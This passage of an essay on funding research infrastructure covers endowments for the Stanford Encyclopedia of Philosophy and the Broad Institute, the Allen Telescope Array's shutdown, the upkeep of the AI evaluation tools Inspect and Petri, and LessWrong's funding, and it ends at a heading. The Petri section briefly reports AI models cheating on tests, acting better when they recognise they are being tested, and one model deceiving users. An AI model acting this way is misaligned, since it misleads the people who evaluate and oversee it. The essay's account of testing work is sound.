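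Libraries also got a promise that Stanford would return their dues, with any unspent growth, if the encyclopedia closed. If the encyclopedia moves to another institution, the money goes with it. Stanford invests the dues alongside its own endowment but keeps separate accounts for them and may spend the income only on the encyclopedia.

Libraries that have paid in full may also store copies of the encyclopedia and put them online if it ever closes, which is a clearer plan for a successor's failure than most resources have. Readers would then keep the existing entries, although somebody else would have to organise the authors to revise them.

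Libraries have much less protection if the encyclopedia merely gets worse. They can't withdraw their money while it continues, and the plan gave them seats on a governing board only once they had raised their full $3 million, which they had not done by 2010.

### The crash and the gap

Stanford's endowment lost between 20% and 30% of its value in the second half of 2008. The encyclopedia expected at least $160,000 from its fund for that financial year, against a budget of $214,050, and Stanford promised $56,250 to fill the gap. But the $160,000 was based on the fund's value before the crash. A lasting fall of 25% would eventually have cut the annual payout to $120,000 and widened the gap from about $54,000 to about $94,000.

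Stanford bases payouts on an average of several years, which delays the effect of a crash and softens it if markets recover. The university covered the fund's shortfalls, but its own budget depended on the same investments, so even with averaging, both were likely to be short of money at the same time.

Few libraries joined after 2008. The editors thought the recession was partly to blame, but other causes may have mattered more. Libraries had already contributed more than the $1.5 million needed to earn the whole matching grant, so a new member no longer brought in any federal money. The libraries that cared most about philosophy had probably also joined by then. By 2010 the shortfall had grown from $700,000 to $1 million, because the missing money had earned nothing.

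The editors then asked readers for money. Robeyns (2009), in *Join the Friends of the SEP society*, encouraged fellow academics to join a new scheme in which individuals pay $5 to $25 a year for well-formatted PDF copies of entries, while the web versions remain free. By 2010 these dues supplied 5–10% of the budget, and Stanford was covering the remaining gap each year.

Stanford University has not been able to stop supporting the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia lists three university offices first among its current supporters, followed by the library fund, funds from a company and individual donors, and readers' dues. It gives no amounts, so the endowment's current share of the funding is unclear.

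The original endowment target would not have been enough for long, because the encyclopedia kept growing. In early 2009 it had 1,000 entries and the equivalent of 1.95 full-time staff. By January 2014 it had 1,401 entries and 2.75 staff, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Letter to Professional Scholars*. Even at 2009 salaries, that staff would have cost about $280,000 a year, which would require an endowment of $5.6 million. Still, the encyclopedia has now been free for 31 years, and its income no longer depends on winning the next grant.

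### What permanence costs

The endowment that a resource needs is its yearly cost C divided by the payout rate s:

E = C / s

A resource that costs $1 million a year needs an endowment of $20 million at a 5% payout rate, or $25 million at 4%. If the payout rate exceeds the real return (what the investments earn after inflation and fees), the fund shrinks in real terms until it is empty.

A term fund, which runs down to zero, needs less. A payment due t years from now requires C / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the real return. Adding up these sums for n yearly payments, the first of them a year from now, gives

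T = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

The table shows the sum needed to pay $1 million a year, rising with inflation. The last column assumes the endowment pays out exactly its real return.

| Real return | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $8.5 million | $14.9 million | $19.6 million | $33.3 million |
| 4% | $8.1 million | $13.6 million | $17.3 million | $25.0 million |
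| 5% | $7.7 million | $12.5 million | $15.4 million | $20.0 million |

A donor who is willing to fund $1 million a year for thirty years can make the support permanent for another $4.6 million if the endowment returns 5%, or another $13.7 million if it returns 3%. If the donor puts in $20 million expecting 5% and gets 3%, the money will run out after 31 years.

The table also assumes that the resource never becomes more expensive in real terms. If its cost grows by a fraction g each year after inflation, the endowment has to be

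E = C / (r − g)

This works only when the growth rate of costs, g, is smaller than the rate of return, r. Otherwise no endowment is large enough. With a 5% return, cost growth of 2% a year raises the necessary endowment from $20 million to $33.3 million, and growth of 4% raises it to $100 million.

A donor who ignores rising costs may not notice the mistake for years. If the $20 million fund earns its 5% but costs grow by 3% a year after inflation, the money runs out in the 27th year. If costs grow by 6%, it runs out in the 20th.

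A term fund can cope with costs that outpace returns, since it has to last for only a limited time. Its size is then

T = C × (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^n) / (r − g)

If costs grow 6% a year and the fund earns 5%, ten years of support costs $9.9 million, compared with $7.7 million if costs are steady. Twenty years costs $20.9 million, compared with $12.5 million. So when costs are rising fast, a twenty-year fund can cost more than a permanent one would if costs were steady.

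### An experiment made permanent

The Broad Institute does its own research but also shares data and tools freely with outside scientists. Eli and Edythe Broad launched it in 2004 with Harvard and MIT but chose not to endow it at first. MIT News' *Philanthropists Eli and Edythe L. Broad make unprecedented gift* reports that they committed $100 million over ten years to test whether scientists from both universities and their hospitals would make faster progress together. They doubled the sum in late 2005. California Healthline's *Broad Institute To Receive Additional $100M for Genomic Research* reports that the institute received it at $20 million a year.

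In September 2008, less than halfway through the ten years, the Broads announced an endowment of $400 million. Eli Broad said that none of their other gifts had produced such good returns and that they wanted to make sure the work continued. The institute's director, Eric Lander, argued that the experiment had shown they could build a successful institute, but that it would take decades to find out whether it could transform human health. Broad Institute's *Eli and Edythe L. Broad announce $400 million endowment* also quotes the biologist David Baltimore, who praised the couple for having "recognized success, and only then, guaranteed longevity".

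There was evidence that the experiment had succeeded, since the institute's researchers had helped to catalogue human genetic variation, found new genetic risk factors for diseases such as diabetes, and sequenced the genomes of more than 20 mammals. But the donors and the two universities that ran the experiment declared it a success themselves, and all of them had reasons to want it to continue. A foundation that copies this approach would do better to ask outsiders to judge the results.

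At a 5% payout, $400 million yields $20 million a year, the same amount the Broads had been giving. A fund to provide that amount for only ten years would have needed about $154 million, so the permanent endowment cost roughly 2.6 times as much.

The institute was also lucky with its timing. It became an independent nonprofit in July 2009 and received the first $100 million the same day, according to the Broad Foundation's *World's Leading Genomic Medicine Institute Accepts First $100 Million Installment* (2009). The donors therefore still held the money when markets fell. The encyclopedia was less lucky, because it had raised most of its fund before the crash.

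The Broads kept giving after they endowed the institute. In 2013 they added $100 million for its second decade, which brought their total to $700 million, according to Harvard Gazette's *Broad launches next decade with $100M gift* (2013). Other donors contributed too, and the endowment reached $1.38 billion in June 2025.

The Broad Institute's endowment still pays for only a small part of its work. Its *Independent Auditors' Reports* for the year to June 2025 shows a payout of $47.0 million against expenses of $805.7 million. Federal grants and contracts brought in about $253 million, more than five times the payout. The institute would need an endowment of about $17 billion to cover all its expenses from investments.

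The endowment gives the institute money it can use quickly. Lander told Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, that with unrestricted funds the institute could start on a good idea at once instead of waiting two years for a government grant. In 2025, about $38 million of the payout had no donor restrictions.

The institute's payout rule is a useful model for smaller funds. Each year's payout is 70% of the previous year's, adjusted for inflation, plus 30% of what 4.7% of the endowment was worth two years earlier. Suppose a fund has been paying $1 million a year under this rule, then loses 20% of its value and doesn't recover. Leaving inflation aside, it pays $1 million, $940,000 and $898,000 over the next three years. Without smoothing, the payout would fall to $800,000 at once, and the resource might have to lay off staff within months.

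Smoothing could drain a fund after a very large fall in its value, so the institute also limits payouts. A payout above 6% of the endowment's value in the previous year needs the unanimous approval of the institute, Harvard, MIT and the Broad Foundation. The Broad Foundation, as the original donor, can therefore still veto unusually high spending.

### Whether to pay forever

People who favour endowments point first to independence. A resource with its own income can turn down a grant with unsuitable conditions and survive a gap in other funding. The encyclopedia never had to accept a publisher as a partner. But it still depends on Stanford, which invests its money and employs its staff. Keeping a fund inside a university may also expose it to the university's taxes. Harvard University (2025) expected a substantial increase in the federal tax on its endowment income from the 2027 financial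 year.

The encyclopedia's endowment has only partly saved its staff from raising money every year. The campaign took four years and relied heavily on volunteers, and one employee of a library network spent a quarter of their time on the billing for two years. The editors then had to recruit individual members. Until an endowment is complete, a resource's staff have to run a fundraising campaign and also fill a yearly funding gap, so a foundation should probably not count on others to complete the endowment after it leaves.

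Most foundations keep their capital invested, whether or not they endow the resources they fund. A foundation that keeps $20 million, earns 5% and gives a resource $1 million a year provides the same income as a $20 million endowment with the same return. Critics object that an endowment locks up a lot of capital, since the $20 million could instead pay for two and a half similar resources for ten years.

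An endowment makes the resource more secure, but the foundation gives up the freedom to change its mind about funding it. Losing that freedom matters a lot to a foundation whose priorities may change, but little to one that plans to spend all its money and close.

Secure funding may also make a resource's editors complacent. One librarian asked Zalta what reason the editors would have to maintain quality once libraries could no longer cancel. He replied that subject editors and a board of Stanford philosophers monitored quality, and that the project reported to the university's dean of research.

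The volunteers are probably a better safeguard. Philosophers write entries because publishing in a respected work helps their careers. Susanna Siegel of Harvard told Ithaka S+R that the letter offering her tenure had mentioned her entry. If standards slipped, good authors would stop writing, and the encyclopedia would have little to publish. The Broad Institute has a similar safeguard because it has to win most of its income from other funders. A resource with no volunteers and an endowment that paid for all its work would have neither safeguard.

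An endowment may also outlast its purpose. A fund can keep paying for a database long after researchers have moved to a better one. The encyclopedia's promise to return the money only partly solves this problem, because it takes effect when the project closes, and the people best placed to close the project depend on it for their jobs. Donors could instead have an outside panel review the resource every ten years and give the panel the power to redirect the money.

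A foundation can also wait before endowing a resource, and waiting needs no extra money. With $20 million and a 5% return after inflation, it can set aside $7.7 million to support the resource for ten years and keep the other $12.3 million invested. After ten years, the invested money will have grown to $20 million in today's money, enough to endow the resource permanently. If nobody needs the resource by then, the foundation can spend the money on something else. The staff bear the risk, because they have only a promise that the foundation will consider an endowment, and its next president may not feel bound by that. The foundation and the staff could agree in writing on what the resource has to achieve, who will judge it and when the foundation must decide.

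## The Allen Telescope Array: operating money runs out

The Broads' endowment gives their institute an income indefinitely, but Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his family foundation paid mainly to design and build a radio telescope. The telescope, called the Allen Telescope Array, opened in northern California in October 2007 and stopped observing in April 2011 because its operator could no longer pay to run it. It restarted that December with help from the public and the US Air Force, and it now runs largely on private gifts.

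### Forty-two dishes out of 350

The array's main purpose is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI. Astronomers look for radio signals much narrower in frequency than any from a known natural source. NASA paid for some early searches, but Congress cancelled its programme in 1993, and researchers mostly had to borrow time on telescopes built for other work. Between 1998 and 2000 the SETI Institute, a California nonprofit, and its colleagues held workshops with Silicon Valley technologists. They concluded that the field needed its own telescope.

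They planned 350 small dishes and computers that would combine their signals into one sharp picture. Affordable computers could not yet do this, but the technologists were confident that they soon would. Scoles, in *How Jill Tarter helped bring SETI’s alien-seeking Allen Telescope Array to life*, puts the first cost estimate at $25 million.

By 2007 the builders had spent $50 million and finished 42 dishes, according to Scientific American's *Budget crunch mothballs telescopes built to search for alien signals*. Allen had contributed half of the money, and his gifts eventually passed $30 million. The $50 million comes to nearly $1.2 million a dish, but the SETI League, a membership society, points out that most of it went on research and development. A 2007 estimate put the remaining 308 dishes at about $41 million, or $133,000 each, but nobody supplied the money.

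The SETI Institute raised the money for construction, and the University of California, Berkeley, was to operate the telescope and pay its running costs. They agreed to split the observing time equally. Berkeley was a sensible choice, since it had operated the Hat Creek observatory, where the array stands, for about fifty years. But it relied on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a supplement from the state of California.

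### How the money ran out

The array cost about $1.5 million a year to operate, or 3% of what it had cost to build. Most of this paid a staff of eight to ten, according to the Coeur d'Alene Press. The SETI Institute needed at least another $1 million a year for its own scientists.

Both of Berkeley's funding sources shrank. The NSF's funding for Hat Creek fell to about a tenth of its former level, according to *Status of the Allen Telescope Array* (2011), a letter to donors from the SETI Institute's chief executive, Tom Pierson. California was also short of money. Shostak's *Will the Allen Telescope Array Soon Resume its Scrutiny of the Skies?* explains that the university had to cut its yearly spending by hundreds of millions of dollars, which affected its research projects.

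The institute began looking for a replacement more than two years before the shutdown, within about eighteen months of the array's opening. Its best prospect was the Air Force, which wanted to know whether the array could help track satellites and space debris. The Air Force paid for some of this work before the shutdown, but by April 2011 the federal government's budget problems had delayed further money.

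That February, the head of the TED conferences had told an audience that the array would have to stop operating unless someone rescued it. Nobody did, and Berkeley put the array into "hibernation" on 15 April. Neither partner seems to have had a reserve large enough to cover the gap, and nobody else had agreed to pay if Berkeley couldn't.

### Mothballing a telescope

The telescope still cost money while it was in hibernation. Its receivers contain delicate amplifiers that work at very low temperatures, and the cooling had to stay on to protect them. Tarter, who led the SETI research at the institute, writes in *The Allen Telescope Array is back!* (2011) that the institute also kept the site secure and moved its computers into storage. Two part-time workers looked after the dishes, which pointed at the southern horizon and collected no data.

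SETIGuy (2011), an anonymous Slashdot commenter who claimed inside knowledge, wrote in *Allen Telescope Array Shut Down* that this could last only about six months. After that, according to the commenter, the operators would have had to take the telescopes apart to protect the sensitive parts, and reassembling them would have been expensive. Tarter confirms that closing for good would have brought another expense, because the array stood on land used under a US Forest Service permit, and the site would have needed cleaning up if the permit ended. The institute had to work with Berkeley to put this off.

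Work on the restart began on 1 September. The team greased bearings, reinstalled computers, repaired a frozen compressor and rewrote software for the array's new tasks. Observing resumed on 5 December, after a break of nearly eight months that included more than three months of restart work.

The full cost of the restart is hard to work out, because the Air Force paid an undisclosed part of it. The array also lost some of its staff. Berkeley's announcement of its departure, *UC Berkeley passes management of Allen Telescope Array to SRI* (2012), reports that four of the six employees laid off in 2011 came back to work for the new operator.

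Mothballing at least preserved the dishes, which are still in use fifteen years later. It would be less useful for a service that lets outside researchers study AI models, because the service's chips would lose much of their value while idle.

### What the public paid for

Pierson's letter set a target of $5 million, enough for two years of operations and research. The institute then asked the public for $200,000 through a website called SETIstars. By mid-August it had $223,000 from 2,557 donors, an average of $87 each, according to Agence France-Presse's *Jodie Foster helps keep search for aliens alive* (2011). Jodie Foster, who had starred in a film about a similar search, was among the donors.

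The total had passed $230,000 by the time observing resumed, Wall reports in *SETI's Search for Intelligent Alien Life Resumes*. That would have paid for about eight weeks of operations, or less than five if it also had to support the scientists. The institute expected to keep the array running at least until the end of the year, but that plan also depended on Air Force money, according to International Business Times' *Donors helping to reboot California listening post for aliens*.

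The appeal suited a one-off expense, and it helped pay to reinstall the institute's signal-processing equipment. Salaries, however, have to be paid every year. Covering the array's running costs would take about 17,000 donors a year giving $87 each, and people may give less readily once the emergency is over. Anyone running an alignment website that asks its readers for money also has to work out how many donors it would need each year.

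### A new operator and a new donor

In April 2012 SRI International, a nonprofit research organisation that also managed the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, took over the observatory from Berkeley. According to SpaceNews, SRI had an Air Force contract to track space objects with the array. The SETI Institute continued its search there, and both organisations contributed to the running costs. The Air Force work kept the array open, but the SETI search had to share observing time with it.

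The next large gifts came from Franklin Antonio, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm. He gave $3.6 million in 2012 for more sensitive receivers. A larger refit began in late 2019, according to *Characterization of the Repeating FRB 20220912A with the Allen Telescope Array* (2023). By the time that paper was written, the SETI Institute, which had most wanted the telescope, both owned and operated it, and so had become responsible for its upkeep.

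Antonio's money has supported operations as well as the refit, as Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*. They also thank other private donors, including Greg Papadopoulos, one of the technologists who helped plan the array, and Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded SETI programme.

Antonio died in 2022 and left the institute $200 million to endow its research. A 5% payout would provide $10 million a year, more than six times what the array cost to run in 2011, but the array has to share that money with the institute's other research. The bequest makes another shutdown for lack of $1.5 million much less likely, although nobody could have planned on it in 2007.

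The array still has 42 dishes, 28 of which have the new receivers. Its largest survey so far looks directly away from the Sun, because observers in that direction could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun and might choose that moment to send a signal. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reports that the survey has covered about 12% of its planned area in 126 observing sessions. The researchers have scheduled ten positions for a second look. In the pilot study, every signal they inspected was noise or human-made interference.

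Astronomers also use the array for other research. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026) lists studies of brief radio bursts from distant galaxies, flares from X-ray-emitting stars, and an object from outside the solar system. The survey's software is open source, so other groups can reuse it. A full year of the survey would produce about as much data as the observatory's server can hold, so the team keeps the results but deletes the original recordings from any session without a promising signal.

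### Why the array stopped

The recession is the simplest explanation. Franck Marchis, an astronomer who worked for both partners, said it had discouraged private donors and delayed the array's expansion, according to Universe Today's *Budget Woes Put SETI's Allen Telescope Array into "Hibernation"*. The recession also worsened California's finances, so it probably helps explain why the money ran out when it did.

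But the recession cannot fully explain the array's problems. Before it began, the builders had already spent twice the original estimate on an eighth of the planned dishes. The economy later recovered, but the array still has 42 dishes. Other radio astronomy projects also still had money. Berkeley kept working at another Californian array that it helped to run, while South Africa and Australia were building larger telescopes on the same principle.

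Another explanation is that the array was too small to win grants against those larger telescopes. Geoff Bower, its director at Berkeley, said in 2012 that at its current size the array "can't compete against other facilities for our scientific goals". If the NSF's reviewers agreed, Berkeley may have lost its operating grants because the array was missing 308 dishes. Bower was explaining why his laboratory was leaving, so he had a reason to stress the array's limits, but he also knew them well.

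The array's later history only partly supports this. While it was still unfinished, with the same 42 dishes, the Air Force contracted to use it for tracking satellites and Antonio gave millions of dollars for SETI. But neither was paying for the general astronomy that the NSF had been funding. Better receivers also made the array more useful without adding dishes. A finished array would have cost more to run, so completing it would have helped only if the extra grants exceeded the extra costs.

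The weak operating plan best explains why a fall in grants became a shutdown. Berkeley was the only partner responsible for running costs, and both of its usual sources of money could fall at the same time, as they did. A reserve of $1.5 million would have covered the year between the shutdown and SRI's arrival, but it would not have saved the array if no new operator had appeared. The shutdown may also have persuaded donors and the Air Force to act, in which case a reserve might have delayed the rescue.

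Some records could help to settle the question:

- The NSF's reviews of Berkeley's last applications would show whether the size of the array counted against it.
- The budgets of other university observatories in the same grant programme would show whether Hat Creek suffered more than they did. If they all lost about nine-tenths of their funding, the array's design was probably not to blame.
- The partners' plans from before construction would show whether anyone had asked what would happen if Berkeley's grants fell.

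A reserve would have been worth having whatever caused the shortfall. A grant can fall because of a recession or because reviewers prefer a better telescope, and in both cases the operator needs time to find another funder. At a 5% payout, permanent support of $1.5 million a year would have required a $30 million endowment, about as much as Allen gave in total. A fund designed to last ten years would have needed about $11.6 million if it earned 5% after inflation. A one-year reserve would have cost about as much as eleven extra dishes at the 2007 estimate.

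Allen was also in a good position to ask for better terms because he paid in stages. He gave $11.5 million for research and development in 2001 and pledged $13.5 million for construction in 2004, after the design work had succeeded. He could have made the second gift depend on a reserve and on a written promise from someone other than Berkeley to share the running costs. The SETI Institute would then have had to find that partner before building the dishes, while it could still use the $13.5 million to attract one.

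## Inspect and Petri: software for testing AI models changes hands

Software for testing AI models goes out of date quickly because the models keep changing, whereas the Allen Telescope Array's dishes still worked after eight months without an operating budget. Two such tools, Petri and Inspect Evals, have new maintainers. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would trust Petri's results. Inspect Evals had a contract from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. When the contract paid for less work than the maintainers thought necessary, private donors made up the difference for three months. No foundation started either tool, but a foundation handing over alignment infrastructure would face the same problems.

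### What the tools do

Both tools run on Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. JJ Allaire, the founder of the statistics software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at the institute (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). The institute published the code in May 2024.

A test in Inspect has three parts, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. The dataset contains questions or tasks, usually with ideal answers. The solver gets the model to respond, by asking it once or letting it work through many steps with tools. The scorer marks the result. In a simple test, the dataset contains a question about how to store passwords securely, and the scorer uses a model to judge whether the reply matches the ideal answer. In a harder one, the model gets an isolated computer and has to find a hidden piece of text.

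Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers, so researchers can test rival companies' models without writing separate software for each. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then decided to retire its own framework. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) gives the group's reasons, which include avoiding duplicated work and making tests easier to share.

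Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests that run on Inspect. The institute launched it in November 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. Its maintainers rewrite researchers' published tests, such as tests of scientific knowledge or hacking ability, in one format. It had about 90 tests in September 2025 and now has more than 200.

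Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains how Petri uses one AI model to probe another and a third to score the transcript. A researcher picks a short description of a situation, such as a conversation with a user in a manic episode. The "auditor" model plays an invented user for up to 30 turns and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The "judge" model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 kinds of behaviour, such as unprompted flattery, and cites the messages that support each score.

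### Why testing software needs constant upkeep

Testing software depends on many things its maintainers don't control, including the AI models. Meridian Labs' list of changes to Petri describes several faults that the maintainers had to find and fix. A Gemini model from Google rejected Petri's description of a tool as too complex, and xAI's Grok rejected a different detail of the same description. Sometimes the judge model refused to score a transcript, which crashed the test. The next generation of models will probably cause more faults.

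Researchers can easily miss faults that don't crash a test. Users told Arcadia Impact, which maintained Inspect Evals in 2025, about faults that had gone unnoticed, such as badly configured tools or models that had found a way to cheat. Updates to other software can also change how a test works without warning. If a broken tool makes a model fail a hacking test, the model looks less dangerous than it is.

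Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. The team rewrote Petri's situations by hand to make them more believable, and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these reduced the Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But the rewriting also made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A better score can therefore mean that the test is weaker, and somebody has to read the transcripts to check.

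Adding a test to a collection takes care too. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers added tests to Inspect Evals, working in groups for five weeks with one manager for every five to ten engineers. The volunteers ran each rewritten test on leading models and checked that the scores came within 5% of the published ones. Discrepancies were fairly common, because researchers often don't publish their exact settings. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of a test or stopped once they had spent $100, so they could miss rare faults. The maintainers had to repeat the manual checks whenever a test's code changed.

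So volunteers save the maintainers some programming but give them more to review. The institute paid for maintenance, while Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, paid for coordinating the volunteers. If funding had grown only for coordination, the maintainers would have had more tests to look after and no more time to do it.

### Petri moves to Meridian Labs

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported on 8 May that Anthropic had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic says it did this so that the tool would be independent of any AI company and its results would be "seen as neutral and credible".

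Anthropic had a credibility problem. In January it had used Petri to compare models from several companies, and its own Claude Opus 4.5 tied for best with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The results may well be right, and Anthropic guarded against favouritism by using auditors from two companies and judges from three. But it had chosen the situations and written the scoring rules, so xAI had an easy reason to dismiss the comparison. A rival company might also hesitate to base its own safety checks on software that a competitor could change.

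The transfer deals with only part of this. Critics could already inspect Petri's open code, but the move changed who decides what goes into the next version. Researchers still choose the auditor and the judge, and the examples in Meridian's documentation use Claude models for both roles, so anyone who copies them will have two Anthropic models examine a model from OpenAI.

Anthropic's announcement compares the move with the company's donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The Linux Foundation collects fees from member companies, but the announcement doesn't mention any funding for Petri. It is unclear who funds Meridian Labs, who appoints its board, or whether Anthropic still contributes money or staff.

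Allaire, who created Inspect, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Meridian and the institute develop Inspect together. Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, but Inspect's code is in a UK government account, so the institute presumably makes the final decision on changes. The institute's red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI models, also works on Petri. If Meridian failed, these staff would know the software well enough to continue the work, provided the institute gave them the time.

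### Whose money is neutral

A nonprofit can be legally independent of AI companies and still rely on money from them or their employees. Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discloses this funding. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% came from OpenAI employees, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce also refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control.

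Readers can use these figures to decide how much weight to give Transluce's findings about Claude, though the figures don't show that Transluce is biased. Equivalent figures for Meridian Labs would be better evidence of Petri's neutrality than Meridian's nonprofit status is.

Funding from outside AI companies also draws criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of AI safety research. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about evaluators' independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. A foundation that took over Petri's costs would probably attract less suspicion than Anthropic did, but a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company might not. Several funders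 with different interests would be safer than one but would take longer to assemble.

### A contract that covered 1.2 posts

With Inspect Evals, the public body came first. Arcadia Impact had managed the collection under contract to the institute since January 2025, and by that autumn it had delivered about £110,000 of work. It had also paid some contractors from its own budget. As the collection gained users and contributors, there was more code to review, so Arcadia asked the institute to increase its capacity from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.

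The institute instead offered a contract worth about £53,000 for September to November 2025, which paid for 1.2 posts. The institute's budget was tight, and a new rule meant that VAT, a 20% sales tax, came out of the contract's total.

Arcadia's maintainers aimed to answer every bug report and proposed change within three days. They calculated that doing so in more than 80% of cases would take at least 68 hours of programmers' time, presumably each week, but they expected to have less than 45. Unless they found more money, they would have to either lose programmers, which would nearly stop most reviews and repairs, or cut the managers who dealt with users and funders.

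This forecast comes from a funding appeal, so Arcadia had a reason to make it alarming, but users' complaints support it. Six of the institute's staff and two from CAISI, its US counterpart, had sent detailed comments that September. Among other problems, users didn't trust some of the tests and spent time checking them themselves. In effect, the institute was paying several of its staff to repeat checks that the maintainers could have done once for everybody.

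Arcadia raised the full $50,000 it asked for on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. This would bring its budget for the three months to £90,000, enough for about three posts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long run.

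Hobbhahn's lower figure was about right. The three posts would cost £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 (roughly $490,000) a year. A term fund would need about £2.8 million to pay for them for ten years if it earned 5% a year after inflation, and more if programmers' pay rose faster than prices.

Arcadia described the $50,000 as bridge funding, but it had no second source of income in view and planned to use the three months to look for one. Hobbhahn and Nanda both said that their money would not last, but neither made the gift conditional on a contribution from a larger funder or from the institute. With only $50,000 at stake, such a condition might only have caused a delay.

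Inspect itself has relied on similar help. Anthony Duong, a programmer, received $10,000 from Hobbhahn for a month's work on Inspect and another $10,000 for a second month. Duong worked five more months without pay and contributed 56 changes to Inspect and related tools, including Inspect Evals. Meridian Labs based parts of two of its own packages on this work. After seven months, Duong was still looking for long-term funding and asking for another $10,000 in the meantime.

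### What has happened since

Inspect Evals has survived and grown, but under another organisation. Jay, its head of technology and standards, mentioned on an online forum that a restructure was under way while Arcadia was still running the project. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists no current funder, so it is unclear whether the institute still pays for the project or a large donor has taken over, as Hobbhahn and Nanda had hoped.

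The project has also stopped accepting code from anyone its maintainers haven't already approved. Other people can report a fault and upload records of the failed test, or list a new test in a register that points to their own code. The project page gives no reason for the change, but the new policy should save reviewers a lot of time. It also shifts some upkeep to the researchers who wrote the listed tests, who in Arcadia's experience seldom have much incentive to do it.

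Donors have meanwhile funded other work on testing. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes three grants for AI evaluation, totaling $763,000. Two funded tests of whether models manipulate people, and the third funded a public dashboard of test results. None went to Inspect Evals or Meridian Labs. The choices were reasonable, since European regulators needed the manipulation tests by August, but someone will have to maintain the new tests and the dashboard too.

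### Paying for upkeep without buying influence

Anthropic publicly explained who would control Petri and why, but not who would pay for it. Arcadia published how much money it had for Inspect Evals and how much it needed, but the later change of maintainer came with much less explanation. The institute's contract covered 59% of the £90,000, which makes it a far better public partner than UNESCO, which allocated 1% of OBIS's core cost. But a three-month contract gives nobody a reason to take a permanent job.

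AI companies benefit from both tools and could easily afford their upkeep. Husain lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have adopted Inspect. But if Anthropic paid Meridian's salaries every year, it could threaten to stop whenever Petri's results embarrassed it. Outsiders would have to trust it not to, which would defeat the purpose of the transfer.

A company could reduce this problem by paying once, when it hands over the software. On the same assumptions as before, about $3.8 million would cover ten years if Petri needed as many staff as Inspect Evals. Anthropic could not withdraw the money once Meridian had it, although Meridian's staff might still hope for a second gift. If several companies contributed equally, the link would weaken further, because each would know that its rivals had paid too.

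The maintainers of Inspect Evals could also charge for guaranteed quick responses while keeping the tests free for everyone. Well-known users sometimes send urgent requests that need an answer within about a day, and the maintainers have tried to keep spare time for them. But paying users' repairs would come first, so tests that only academics or small nonprofits use could stay broken for longer.

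## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum: the main funder withdraws

Private donors kept Inspect Evals going for three months while its maintainers looked for a larger funder. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers publish and criticise work on alignment, have needed such donors for much longer. Their main funder, the foundation Good Ventures, withdrew in 2024 without naming a successor. Lightcone Infrastructure, the small Californian nonprofit that runs both sites, asked the public for at least $2 million in each of the next two winters.

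### What researchers use the sites for

LessWrong is a general discussion forum where AI is a major topic, while the Alignment Forum focuses on research. Lightcone's team built the Alignment Forum and the current version of LessWrong, which opened in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argues in his first big fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum made AI alignment easier to learn. In 2017, he writes, a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn the field from public writing, if it was possible at all, because a few researchers explained their ideas mostly in conversation. He estimates that 20 to 30 hours with the best posts were enough by 2020. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more restrained, and said the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials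 from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

Much of the research on the sites appears nowhere else. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, has his own blog but published an influential essay on how AI could go wrong only on the Alignment Forum.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker through which Good Ventures gives, surveyed about 200 people doing promising work on AI safety and similar problems about what had helped them. It put LessWrong's cost at $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers advice service 80,000 Hours. But Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey, and was unlikely to have included people whom the site had put off. One critic also argues that without LessWrong its authors would write on their own blogs, so a count of posts exaggerates what researchers would lose.

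### What LessWrong costs

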